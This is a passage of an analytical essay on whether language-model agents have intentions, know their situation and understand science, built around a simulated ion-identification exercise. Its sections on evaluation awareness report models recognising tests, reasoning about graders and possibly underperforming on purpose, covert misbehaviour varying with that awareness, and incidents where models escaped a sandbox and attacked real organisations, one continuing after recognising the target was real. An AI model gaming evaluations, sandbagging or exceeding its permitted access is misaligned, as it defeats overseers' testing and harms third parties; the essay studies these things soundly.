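The full definition uses a causal model, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Some variables are decisions, which the agent makes. Others are utilities, numbers that measure how well things go by the agent's standards. The rest are chance variables, such as whether a precipitate forms. Apart from the decision, each variable depends on the variables with arrows into it and on a random background factor. A setting assigns a value to every background factor, specifying, for instance, that the sample contains silver. A policy is a rule for what the agent does given what it observes. Together, the policy and the setting determine the values of all the variables.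 Ward and colleagues allow only one decision, so we have to treat a whole course of testing and answering as the choice of one policy. The causal model represents the world as the agent believes it to be.

Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$, and let $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ be a set of policies that it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of a set of variables $\mathbf{O}$ in setting $\mathbf{e}$ if these conditions hold:

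1. There is a set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that includes all of $\mathbf{O}$ and, for each variable $Y$ in $\mathbf{Y}$, a set of settings $\mathbf{w}^Y$. The setting $\mathbf{e}$ is in $\mathbf{w}^O$ for every $O$ in $\mathbf{O}$.
2. There is an alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ in $\mathrm{REF}(\pi)$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{U} U\right] \leq \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum_{U} U_{\mathbf{Y}_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

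where the sums run over the utility variables and $W$ is the collection of all the sets $\mathbf{w}^Y$.

3. No proper subsets of $\mathbf{Y}$ and of any $\mathbf{w}^Y$ satisfy condition 2.

The left side of the inequality is the utility the agent expects from what it actually does, $\pi$. The right side is the utility it would expect from an alternative if the outcomes in $\mathbf{Y}$, in the chosen settings, stayed as they would have been under $\pi$. If the right side is at least as large, the agent chose $\pi$ over the alternative in order to get those outcomes.

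Condition 1 allows for mixed motives. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and pay less tax, and no single one of these would be enough. $\mathbf{Y}$ must then include all three. The charity also signs her up for its newsletter, but condition 3 excludes this, because the three outcomes are enough without it. The definition also implies that an agent can't intend something it believes it can't affect. The ion agent can intend to know which ion is in the sample, but it can't intend the sample to contain silver.

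We can't directly observe a language model's utilities, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of their definition. It replaces condition 2 with the requirement that the agent changes its policy when someone fixes the outcomes in question. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent always chooses the best policy, however its circumstances change, and drops its original policy whenever an alternative is just as good. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. Almost anything that adapts can also satisfy the behavioural version, perhaps even a thermostat. Ward and colleagues think this version is more appropriate the more closely a system resembles a rational agent.

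They tried the test informally on GPT-4. They told it to make the user say "banana", and when the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, GPT-4 agreed, but if the user had suggested an apple, it went on hinting. By this test, GPT-4 intended the user to say "banana" and did not intend the user to say "apple".

Another of their examples went less well. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4. Alternatively, it may have recognised this from the start, and the mention made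 it give more weight to avoiding harm. The added sentence was meant only to fix the outcome, but on either explanation it also changed something else. This is a general problem with this kind of test, because the tester usually has to fix the outcome by writing something, and language models are sensitive to wording.

### Telling the ion agent the answer

An invented example shows how the test would apply to the ion agent. Suppose the sample contains one of five ions, all equally likely. One agent wants to know which ion it is, and another wants full marks. Each values success at 10, and running all the tests on the sample subtracts 1. An agent that runs them always succeeds and ends up with 9. An agent that skips them and guesses lead is right one time in five, which is worth 2 on average.

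Suppose somebody reliably tells both agents which ion is present. Both should then stop testing, since 10 is better than 9. The agent that wants to know already has the answer, and the agent that wants full marks can submit it. By Ward and colleagues' definition, both agents had intended to find out which ion was present, one for its own sake and the other as a means to the marks. This agrees with their view that an agent intends the necessary steps towards its goal, as a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans.

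Suppose instead that nobody tells the agents the answer, but the examiner guarantees full marks whatever they do. The agent that wants marks should stop testing. Its guess of lead would have been wrong for four of the five ions, but it now gets full marks for those too, so guessing is worth 10. (If the examiner left one of the four out of the guarantee, guessing would be worth only 8, less than the 9 for testing, so the guarantee must cover all four, as condition 3 requires.) The agent that wants to know should carry on testing, because the guarantee gives it no information about the sample.

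So telling the agents the answer should change what both of them do, and only the guarantee of full marks should make them behave differently from each other. An agent that wanted both knowledge and marks might also keep testing after the guarantee, so doing so would not prove that it was indifferent to marks. Neither motive would explain why an agent kept testing when it had both the answer and the guarantee. It might be trying to produce a convincing analysis, or just doing what it usually does. It also matters whether testing takes effort, since if it took none, an agent that wanted only marks might keep running tests out of indifference.

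A real language model would have to believe the guarantee. It might also take "you will get full marks whatever you do" as a hint that nobody cares about the result. The tester should therefore try several wordings, and also a guarantee that ought to make no difference, like the apple in the banana game.

### Whose purpose is it?

Even if the ion agent passed this test, one might object that the purpose belongs to the user, who wants to know which ion is present and uses the agent as an instrument, like a thermometer.

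But a purpose can come from someone else and still be one's own. The technician who measures antibodies got her purpose from her employer, and it still guided her when she stopped the run because the samples had thawed. GPT-4 also got its aim of making the user say "banana" from a prompt, and that aim explains what it wrote. The technician could have refused the job and has her own reasons for doing it, while a model has no obvious equivalent. That seems a good reason not to hold the model responsible for the goal, but it does not show that the goal fails to guide the model.

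A different version of the objection is that the purpose belongs to the training process. The video game CoinRun provides some evidence against this. Researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway. Even a coin placed directly in front of it made no difference. Ward and colleagues conclude that getting the coin was not, by itself, a sufficient reason for what the agent did. If the agent had a purpose, it was not the one that its developers had in mind, so it can't simply have been theirs. (Agents that had trained with the coin in many different places did go after it.)

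### Playing the chemist

Andreas's work suggests another objection. If a model represents the aims of a writer it imitates, the intention behind "I will now test for silver" might belong only to a character the model is playing. An actor who plays a chemist can say the same words without caring what is in the test tube.

The comparison fails because the actor's test tube contains whatever the script says it does. The ion agent has no such script, and its imaginary chemist's choices determine which reagent goes into the simulated sample. If an actor had to identify a different unlabelled sample on stage every night, and the audience could check her answer, she would have to do real chemistry. By Ward and colleagues' definition, she would intend to find out which ion was present, even if she did it only for the play.

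The best performance and the best chemistry would still sometimes differ. Suppose the acid produces a faint cloudiness, which could come from silver or from a dirty test tube. It might make a better story for the chemist to announce that she has found silver, but someone who wanted to know would repeat the test with a clean tube. If an agent reliably repeated such tests, even when nothing in the story called for it, it would be hard to argue that the agent was only acting.

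Whether a model has aims also depends on what we count as the agent. It would be strange to say that a model wants to find out the truth about birds if its next user can turn it into a conspiracy theorist. Frankish mentions that we might instead count each short-lived activation of a model in a chat session as a separate agent. If so, the ion agent exists for a single run, and its aims need last only that long. A passer-by who helps push a stranger's car has an aim, even though it lasts only a minute or two. The drawback is that no agent would be left after the run to answer for the result.

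### Training on long tasks

Many of these arguments date from a time when the typical example was a model trained to predict text and then adjusted to suit human raters. Shanahan thought the adjustment made little difference, because the model still produced likely text, only with a bias towards text that the raters would approve of. Developers now also use reinforcement learning on long tasks, in which a model takes many steps with tools and receives a reward that depends on the outcome. If they trained a model on the ion exercise in this way, a report that named the wrong ion would receive no reward, however well written it was. The model could learn a sequence of tests that no chemist had written down, because the sequence worked. "Likely human text" would then be a poor description of what it produced. The model would still choose one token at a time, but we can infer little from that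 about what its actions are for.

This kind of training also weakens the argument from stability. Millière and Buckner wrote in 2024 that models lacked the human capacity for long-term planning and pursuing goals. To complete a task that takes hundreds of steps, an agent has to keep its sub-goals in order until the end, although it may do so partly by rereading its own record. If its training included a wide variety of tasks, it should also be better at adapting its methods when circumstances change, which makes the behavioural test more suitable for it.

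Frankish's point about needs still holds. A reward is a number that developers use to adjust the network, and the agent does not need it as an animal needs water. The reward also does not determine which aim the agent acquires, as the CoinRun agent showed. During training on the ion exercise, an agent that wanted to know the ion and one that wanted full marks would run the same tests and earn the same rewards, so training would not favour either. But if a flaw in the marking program let an agent get full marks without doing the chemistry, training would favour the one that wanted marks.

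## Can a language model tell what situation it is working in?

Whether an agent wants to identify an ion or get full marks, it needs some idea of its situation before it can act on that aim. The ion exercise has an answer key, and its designers chose which ions a sample could contain, so an odd reading is more likely to be a fault in the simulation than a discovery. If the same agent were given a sample of mine water, nobody would have the answer, the metal might not be on any list, and an odd reading might be the first sign of something nobody was looking for. An agent that mistook one situation for the other could run every test correctly and still be wrong about what it was doing.

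Situational awareness is a model's ability to represent facts about itself and its circumstances, such as whether somebody is testing it. Most research on it comes from safety testers, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Their experiments are rarely about science, but a research agent that couldn't tell a test from real use would have little chance of telling an exercise from an open question.

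### Telling a test from real use

An early sign that a model might recognise a test came in 2024, when Claude 3 Opus speculated during a retrieval task that somebody had inserted the text as a joke or to see whether it was paying attention, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The same year, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, according to the survey *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025). Part of it showed models short excerpts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues followed in 2025 with a test of nine models on 1,000 longer transcripts. The highest score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

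These scores are AUROCs, a standard measure of how well the model separates test transcripts from real ones. The AUROC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each of 12 models read the transcripts and answered up to five questions about each, such as whether it probably came from a benchmark. A model's rating of a transcript was the share of its answers that pointed to a test. Questions that worked well for one model could be nearly useless for another, so the researchers chose the best set for each model. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and the newest model from each of Anthropic,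 OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. It is hard to say whether 0.89 is impressive, because Li and colleagues give no human score for comparison and some of the transcripts might puzzle people too.

The models may also have relied on clues that have little to do with the situation. In a side experiment, six models rated one another's transcripts from real use, and all six rated Claude Opus 4.5's the least test-like. The model that produced a transcript accounted for about 11 percent of the variation in ratings, when it should have accounted for none. Judging a finished transcript is also a different task from recognizing a situation while working in it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, provided that it answers honestly when asked.

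Their most useful result here concerns transcripts from two benchmarks, one of software repairs and one of professional work. When asked where the transcripts came from, GPT-5.4 labelled more than 89 percent of them as tests. When asked whether the likely motive was to get a practical task done or to measure the model, it chose measurement at most 5 percent of the time. These answers need not conflict, since a benchmark can consist of tasks that somebody needed done. So the answer to "does it know that this is a test?", like the answer to "did it know what it was doing?", depends on which description of the work is meant.

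A test also doesn't need to have a known answer, because somebody could test an agent on an unsolved problem. One of the 20 questions in Li and colleagues' pool comes closer to what a research agent would need to know. It asks whether the person making the request already seems to know what a good response would look like.

Researchers can also examine a model's inner states without asking it anything. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, trained on the inner states of six open models, could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 in every model. This shows that the inner states differ between the two kinds of prompt, but not that the models use the difference.

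### When models raise the subject themselves

Better evidence that models use knowledge of their situation comes from what they write unprompted. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported results from giving OpenAI's o3 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. They counted how often o3's private reasoning mentioned that it might be in such a test. The rate rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, although none of the training tasks were about alignment.

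Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, add that the rate stayed at zero on tests of ability, so the model had not simply picked up a habit of suspecting alignment tests everywhere. But they also tracked a broader category they call metagaming, which covers any reasoning about scoring or monitoring that lies outside the scenario the model has been given, such as guesses about what a hidden grader will look for. Metagaming increased on both alignment and ability tests, even where the model's reasoning did not get longer overall.

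It is harder to tell what the model believed. It used "evaluation" and "training" more or less interchangeably, wavered between them, and began using words like "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be checking its work. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found it difficult to tell even whether the model thought it was in an alignment test.

One of their comparisons suggests why. They told the model that it was being evaluated and that a score above a certain threshold would stop its developers from releasing it. Its remarks about evaluation became more frequent during training. In another version, a score below the threshold would stop the release, and there was no such increase, although the model was still being tested. The increase seems to have depended on whether being tested gave the model a reason to do something unusual, such as underperforming on purpose.

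These remarks have some influence on what models do. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), of Apollo Research, describes an experiment in which covert misbehaviour increased when researchers deleted remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks into reasoning that had none. The effect was partial, perhaps because deleting a remark does not remove whatever led the model to write it. The content of the remark probably matters too. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that models think of tests in different ways, which affect their behaviour differently.

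Counting remarks misses anything a model notices but does not mention. The news site Forkast reported that in Apollo's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment testing in 16 percent of samples, compared with 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or it may mention its suspicions less often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya have the same difficulty with o3. In one scenario that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9 percent of samples to 2.7 percent after further training, and they could not yet tell whether the model had stopped reasoning this way or stopped writing it down.

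### True reports without self-knowledge

A model can also say something true about itself without any self-knowledge. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer because its developers trained it to, without having inspected anything. Similarly, the ion agent might write "this is an exercise" only because its prompt reads like one. People also learn about their circumstances this way, as when they learn from a sign on the door that they are in an exam. But they don't learn what they themselves are trying to do this way. If the agent writes "I am trying to find out which ion is present", we would like to know whether anything in the agent made it write that, or whether it is just repeating what chemists usually say in such situations.

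Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sets four conditions for introspection. The model's report of its inner state must be accurate. The report must depend on that state, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must not have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output. It must also have registered the state as its own before reporting it. Suppose somebody stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love", and then asks what it is thinking about. The model may answer "I am thinking about love" because that was the word it was about to produce, without having noticed any inner state.

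To test for this, Lindsey planted concepts in models' activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. For example, he recorded the activations when a model was about to answer "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. The difference was a pattern that represented dust. He then told the model that he might inject a thought, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected anything. To succeed, the model had to say that it detected a thought before it mentioned the word, and then name the concept. The order matters because a model that has already written "dust" can infer from its own output that the thought was injected.

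Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer and strength. When Lindsey injected nothing, the standard Claude models raised no false alarms in 100 trials, though some variants trained to avoid refusals raised many. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so its successes are hard to dismiss as luck. In one odd failure, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied detecting a thought, then added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey did not explain the set-up and only asked the model whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

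Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, replicated the effect in large open models and found that the models could often detect an injection without identifying it. They then guessed common, concrete words like "apple". The experiments are therefore limited evidence about purposes, because a system that can detect only that its processing has been disturbed is far from being able to identify what it is aiming at.

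Training also matters a great deal. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found no false alarms, and concluded that the ability comes largely from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes training a fairly small model to report injected concepts, including some it had not seen in training. A trained report can still be real, since children also have to learn to say what they are thinking. But training makes it risky to measure a model's self-knowledge by how often it gives such reports.

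Another of Lindsey's experiments bears more directly on intention. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer as if the model had written it. Asked about it afterwards, the model normally called the word an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model said it had meant to write the word. So it apparently relied on a trace of what it had been about to say, and not only on whether "bread" suited the conversation. This resembles the shopper, who consults his list to see whether the margarine was a mistake. But Lindsey had, in effect, added "bread" to the model's list, and the model did not detect this. The model was also judging a finished action, whereas Anscombe's practical knowledge is of what one is doing now.

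### What a model is in a position to report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, investigate which of a model's inner states it can report. For each word in the vocabulary, they identified the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word, now or later. They averaged over a thousand varied prompts, which is meant to pick out what the model is ready to say if the occasion arises rather than what it is about to say anyway.

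They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the model answered "Soccer". When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". They then took fuller patterns for many concepts, made in the same way as Lindsey's, and split each into a reportable part and a remainder. The reportable part accounted for only 6 or 7 percent of the pattern's variance, but swapping that part alone put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they swapped the remainder.

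This makes the dependence of reports on inner states much clearer than Lindsey's experiments did. (It does not raise his 20 percent. Gurnee and colleagues also had a version of the injection test, in which the model named the concept in most trials, but they had started its answer with a claim to have detected something. That tests naming, not noticing.)

They also found that a model can use information that is not in a reportable form. Given a passage about past events, the model correctly continued it in the past tense, but "past" did not appear among its reportable states unless the question was about when the events happened. Similarly, a research agent might treat a problem as an exercise, and let that affect how hard it searches, without being able to say so.

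The reverse also happens. During safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared among a model's reportable states when its text contained nothing of the kind. Removing these states could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Researchers can therefore partly check whether a model has noticed a test without mentioning it. However, the method mainly detects concepts that are a single token long, so it may miss a longer one such as "nobody has the answer to this".

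### Real organisations taken for simulated ones

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs involved three models and three organisations. The models' task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The prompt told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a contractor.

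According to Anthropic, all three models at first took the real systems for part of the exercise, but they responded differently to signs that the systems were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually wrote that the system was real, but this did not lead it to stop. Anthropic explains that models which continued after recognising a real system assumed it was part of the challenge, but it describes Opus 4.7 reasoning this way in only two of the four runs. It is unclear what the model thought it was doing in the other two.

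Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that if it was on the real internet, its next step would be a real attack and would not be acceptable. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. It never reconsidered, and interpreted later signs of real activity as scripted. The third model, an unreleased internal Anthropic model, concluded from the evidence that its target was real, and stopped.

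The mistake about the year is understandable, because a model learns about the world from text that ends some time before anyone uses it. The present can therefore look made up. Hobbhahn had described the problem months earlier. Models were sometimes so confused about dates that test designers had to adapt their scenarios to the models' false beliefs, and one of OpenAI's o4-mini models would not accept that a successor could be called anything but GPT-5. Making a test more realistic could therefore make it seem fake to the model. The worry for a research agent is that it might mistake a surprising but real measurement for a flaw in a test.

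Mythos 5 seems to have been wrong about what it was doing. It had both descriptions available, "solving an exercise" and "attacking a real company", and settled on the false one. It was like a man who pumps poisoned water into a house without knowing about the poison, although Mythos 5 had more reason to suspect. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that the company was real. Opus 4.7 differs because, by its own account, it had the relevant fact. It represented the situation correctly, at least in part, but this did not change what it did.

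Six runs are too few to support a firm conclusion. The models faced different scenarios, and Anthropic warns that this was not a controlled comparison. Its account of what the models believed also relies heavily on their written reasoning, which may be incomplete.

### The same problem, once as an exercise and once as an open question

A controlled comparison for science would give an agent the same research problem twice, once as an exercise with a known answer and once as an open question, and look for differences in how it worked. No well-known published experiment seems to have done this. The closest may be *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports a test of 35 open models on the same harmful requests under different framings. Calling the situation hypothetical made a few models more willing to comply, one of them by 30 percentage points. Calling it real lowered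 average compliance by around 5 points, as did saying that a grader would assess the response. Most of the differences for individual models were not statistically significant.

Refusing a harmful request is not much like testing for silver, but the result matters for designing a scientific version of the experiment. "This is real" and "someone will grade this" describe very different situations, yet they moved the models in the same direction. An agent might therefore work harder on an open question only because the wording suggested that somebody would check. The experiment should separately vary whether anyone already has the answer and whether anyone will examine the work, giving four versions of the ion task with identical samples and tools. The researchers could record how many further tests the agent runs once one ion fits, whether it repeats a doubtful reading, and how often it reports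 that it cannot tell. They would also need to check that the agent believed what they told it, since Mythos 5 shows how a model can reason its way into disbelieving something true.

If the agent behaved the same way in all four versions, it might be holding itself to the same standard everywhere, as a good technician would, or it might not have noticed the difference. A sample containing a metal that is not on the list of options could help to show which explanation is right. In an exercise where the agent is told that the sample contains one of the listed ions, the sensible response is to submit the one that fits best and perhaps add that the fit is poor. With mine water, where the list is only somebody's guess, the sensible conclusion is that the list is wrong. An agent that submitted the nearest ion both times, without comment, would be treating the open question as an exercise, even if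 it had described itself as a chemist.

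## What is scientific understanding, and do language models have any?

An agent could recognise that there is an open question about its mine water without understanding why silver chloride dissolves in ammonia. Scientific understanding means grasping why something happens and how it would change under other conditions. It requires more than correct prediction, but philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

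### An oracle that is always right

Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine an oracle that always correctly predicts the outcome of a particle physics experiment, the products of a chemical reaction or the function of a protein. They think this would not satisfy scientists, who would also want to grasp how the predictions come about. They see AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as such an oracle for one part of biology.

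*Explainable AI and the Nature of Understanding* recounts the physicist David Deutsch's argument that even with the oracle, we would still need to know which experiments to ask it about. Suppose a chemist wants a better battery. She can find out from the oracle how well any given material would work, but there are far too many materials to ask about them all. She needs some idea of what makes a battery good to choose which ones to ask about.

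The philosopher Carl Hempel thought understanding was only a psychological by-product of scientific work, so philosophers of science could ignore it. Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks disagree, and tie understanding to what scientists can do. In de Regt's version, scientists understand a phenomenon if they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, does not contradict itself, and rests on a theory that is intelligible to them. A theory is intelligible if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, somebody who thinks of a gas as a crowd of fast-moving molecules can see, without calculating by how much, that heating it in a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

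De Regt's standard, which excludes calculation, fits Deutsch's point well, because someone who can see roughly what would happen can tell which calculations are worth doing. The standard may seem unfair to a machine, since calculating may be easier for it than anything else. But De Regt offers it only as a sufficient condition, so a theory might be intelligible in some other way.

### What, why and what if

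De Regt and other philosophers and scientists turned this account into a proposed test for both people and machines in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024). They hold that understanding is an ability, whatever goes on inside the agent that has it. We find out whether a student understands physics by giving her an exam, without inspecting her brain, and they see no reason to treat language models differently. They also doubt that understanding is a kind of knowledge, since scientists often understand things using theories that are strictly false.

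At the lowest level of their test, the agent must supply information, such as the charge of the electron (about $-1.6 \times 10^{-19}$ coulombs). It may remember this or look it up. This level checks only that the agent has the materials for an explanation.

At the next level, the agent must give the explanation itself, for example by answering "Why is charge conserved?" One good answer is that Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, imply that the charge inside a region can change only if a current carries charge across its boundary, so charge can move but cannot appear from nowhere or vanish. Because an agent could copy this answer from a textbook, Barman and colleagues recommend asking a variety of why-questions whose answers are hard to find, such as why one patient recovered and another didn't on the same treatment.

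The highest level asks how things would be different in other circumstances. One of their questions is what would happen to the period of a mass on a spring if we changed the spring constant, which measures how stiff the spring is. For a mass $m$ and a spring constant $k$, the period is

$$T = 2\pi\sqrt{\frac{m}{k}}$$

so a spring four times as stiff would halve it. A pocket calculator could manage that much. But Barman and colleagues also ask what would happen if the spring broke. The formula would no longer apply, and an agent that went on computing periods would show that it had no idea what the formula was for.

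Barman and colleagues keep the lower levels because they want to know how close an agent has come when it fails at the top, even though an agent that can answer what-if questions can presumably answer the others. They called on each scientific community to write its own questions, and did not run the test themselves.

Barman and colleagues deliberately leave intention out of their account. They explain in a footnote that an agent, in their sense, must have some autonomy, interact and adapt, but needs neither intentionality nor freedom. So an agent could get full marks without aiming at anything. It is less clear whether it could do so without intentionality in the philosophers' sense, because the lowest level requires a representation of the phenomenon, and a representation has to be about something. Barman and colleagues could reply that they ask only for correct answers and leave it to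 others to say what those answers are about.

Krenn and colleagues had suggested a different test, in which a machine teaches a human student and a referee then questions them both. The machine passes if the referee cannot tell whose explanations are better. Barman and colleagues object that a machine might fail because its student was slow, and that it would pass if it and the student were equally wrong. They would rather examine the student before and after the lessons, and the machine separately.

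### What an exam assumes

The comparison with students depends on the assumption that people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. This is why a short exam works for people, according to *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025). Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake when defining a haiku and when writing one, so a few well-chosen questions are enough to reveal it. If a language model can go wrong in ways that no person does, it might pass the exam without understanding the subject.

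They define this precisely. An interpretation of a concept is a function $f$ that marks every relevant definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and $f^*$ is the correct one. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if any human interpretation that agrees with $f^*$ on all of $S$ agrees with it everywhere, and no smaller set would do. A model has potemkin understanding, named after the fake villages, if

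$$f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S, \text{ but } f \neq f^*.$$

Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as a keystone. They tested seven models (Llama 3.3, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL) on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 percent of the time. But when the models had defined a concept correctly, they still misclassified examples about 27 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. (The published figure is 0.55 because it is scaled so that guessing scores 1.) They also failed about 40 percent of the time when asked to write or edit an example of a concept they had defined correctly. GPT-4o, for instance, explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, failed to complete a poem that used it, and then acknowledged that its words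 did not rhyme.

The models' answers were also inconsistent. Mancoridis and colleagues asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example. GPT-4o's answer conflicted with the original request about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons at length before it answers, almost never had this problem. But when o3-mini graded its own answers to questions it had generated, its grades differed from the expected ones about a third of the time.

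These results are good evidence that a correct definition from one of these models meant less than it would have from a student. They are weaker evidence that the models lacked understanding, because a critic who can define a sonnet perfectly may still write a bad one. Mancoridis and colleagues respond with examples of mistakes they think no competent person would make, rather than scores from people who took the same test. The concepts they tested also come from outside the natural sciences. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

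The method would be easy to apply to the ion agent. Silver chloride dissolves in ammonia because the ammonia binds the silver ions, which lets more of the solid dissolve. An agent that can explain this should also expect the white precipitate to return if someone adds enough nitric acid, because the acid ties up the ammonia. If the agent explained the reaction correctly but expected the solution to stay clear, its explanation would be a potemkin.

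### The table and the equation

Barman and colleagues' view that only abilities matter has well-known rivals. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, compare them using two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measurements in a table and gets 83 percent of the test questions right. EQUATION computes the distance as $d = \tfrac{1}{2}gt^2$ and gets only 76 percent right, because it ignores air resistance. Most people would hesitate to say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better.

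On what Chen and colleagues call a model-based account, EQUATION understands more because it contains something that represents how distance depends on time. On an ability-based account, only performance counts, but a defender of this account can still prefer EQUATION because it can answer questions about times that aren't in the table, and LOOK-UP can't. The two accounts often agree in practice, but on an ability-based account understanding consists in performing well, whereas on a model-based account a good test score is only evidence of what is inside the system.

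Some philosophers also require the right history, such as having learned from real falling objects or from people who had seen them. Others require some kind of experience, as when a mother tells her thirteen-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. Chen and colleagues recommend saying exactly which system is supposed to understand what, and on which account, without choosing among the accounts themselves. For a research agent, it matters whether we mean the model alone or the model with its tools, because an agent that can run a simulation may answer what-if questions that the model alone could not.

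### Orbits without gravity

Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had worked out that they move in ellipses. Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses, and we can also use it to work out things that we couldn't from the ellipses alone, such as what would happen to a planet on a circular orbit if the sun suddenly lost half its mass. A planet on a circular orbit of radius $r$ around a mass $M$ moves at a speed $v$ given by $v^2 = GM/r$, where $G$ is a constant. To escape from a mass $M'$ at the same distance, it would need $v^2 = 2GM'/r$. If $M'$ is half of $M$, the two speeds are equal, so the planet would just escape.

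In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits makes the same step from Kepler to Newton. (Vafa and Mullainathan worked on both this study and the one on potemkins.) They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each represented by the positions of its sun and planets at regular intervals. The network accurately predicted where planets would go next, even in solar systems it had not seen, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

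Vafa and colleagues used a method they call an inductive bias probe to find out what the network had learned. In Newtonian mechanics, what happens next depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. They made 100 small datasets in which the right answer depended only on these quantities, trained a copy of the network further on each one, and looked at how each copy extended the pattern to new cases. If the network had organised its knowledge around Newton's quantities, it should have treated two orbits alike when those quantities were alike. Instead, it often gave similar answers for very different orbits and different answers for similar ones.

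Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict the force on a planet, then used a program that searches for a formula to fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the formula that best fit the network's predictions was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not include distance. Four other samples produced four other formulas. When they applied the same procedure to a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions, it recovered Newton's law every time.

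Unlike this network, language models are trained on text about Newton. Vafa and colleagues therefore ran a test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at 10 of them, without mentioning that the numbers were forces, and asked for the missing values. The results over five solar systems were mostly poor. The force multiplied by the squared distance is constant along each orbit, so a physicist who thought of gravity could have filled in the rest. The models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked, but they mostly failed to recognise a case of it. However, the test was small, and the models had to write out hundreds of numbers without the calculator a research agent would use.

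### A better-designed network

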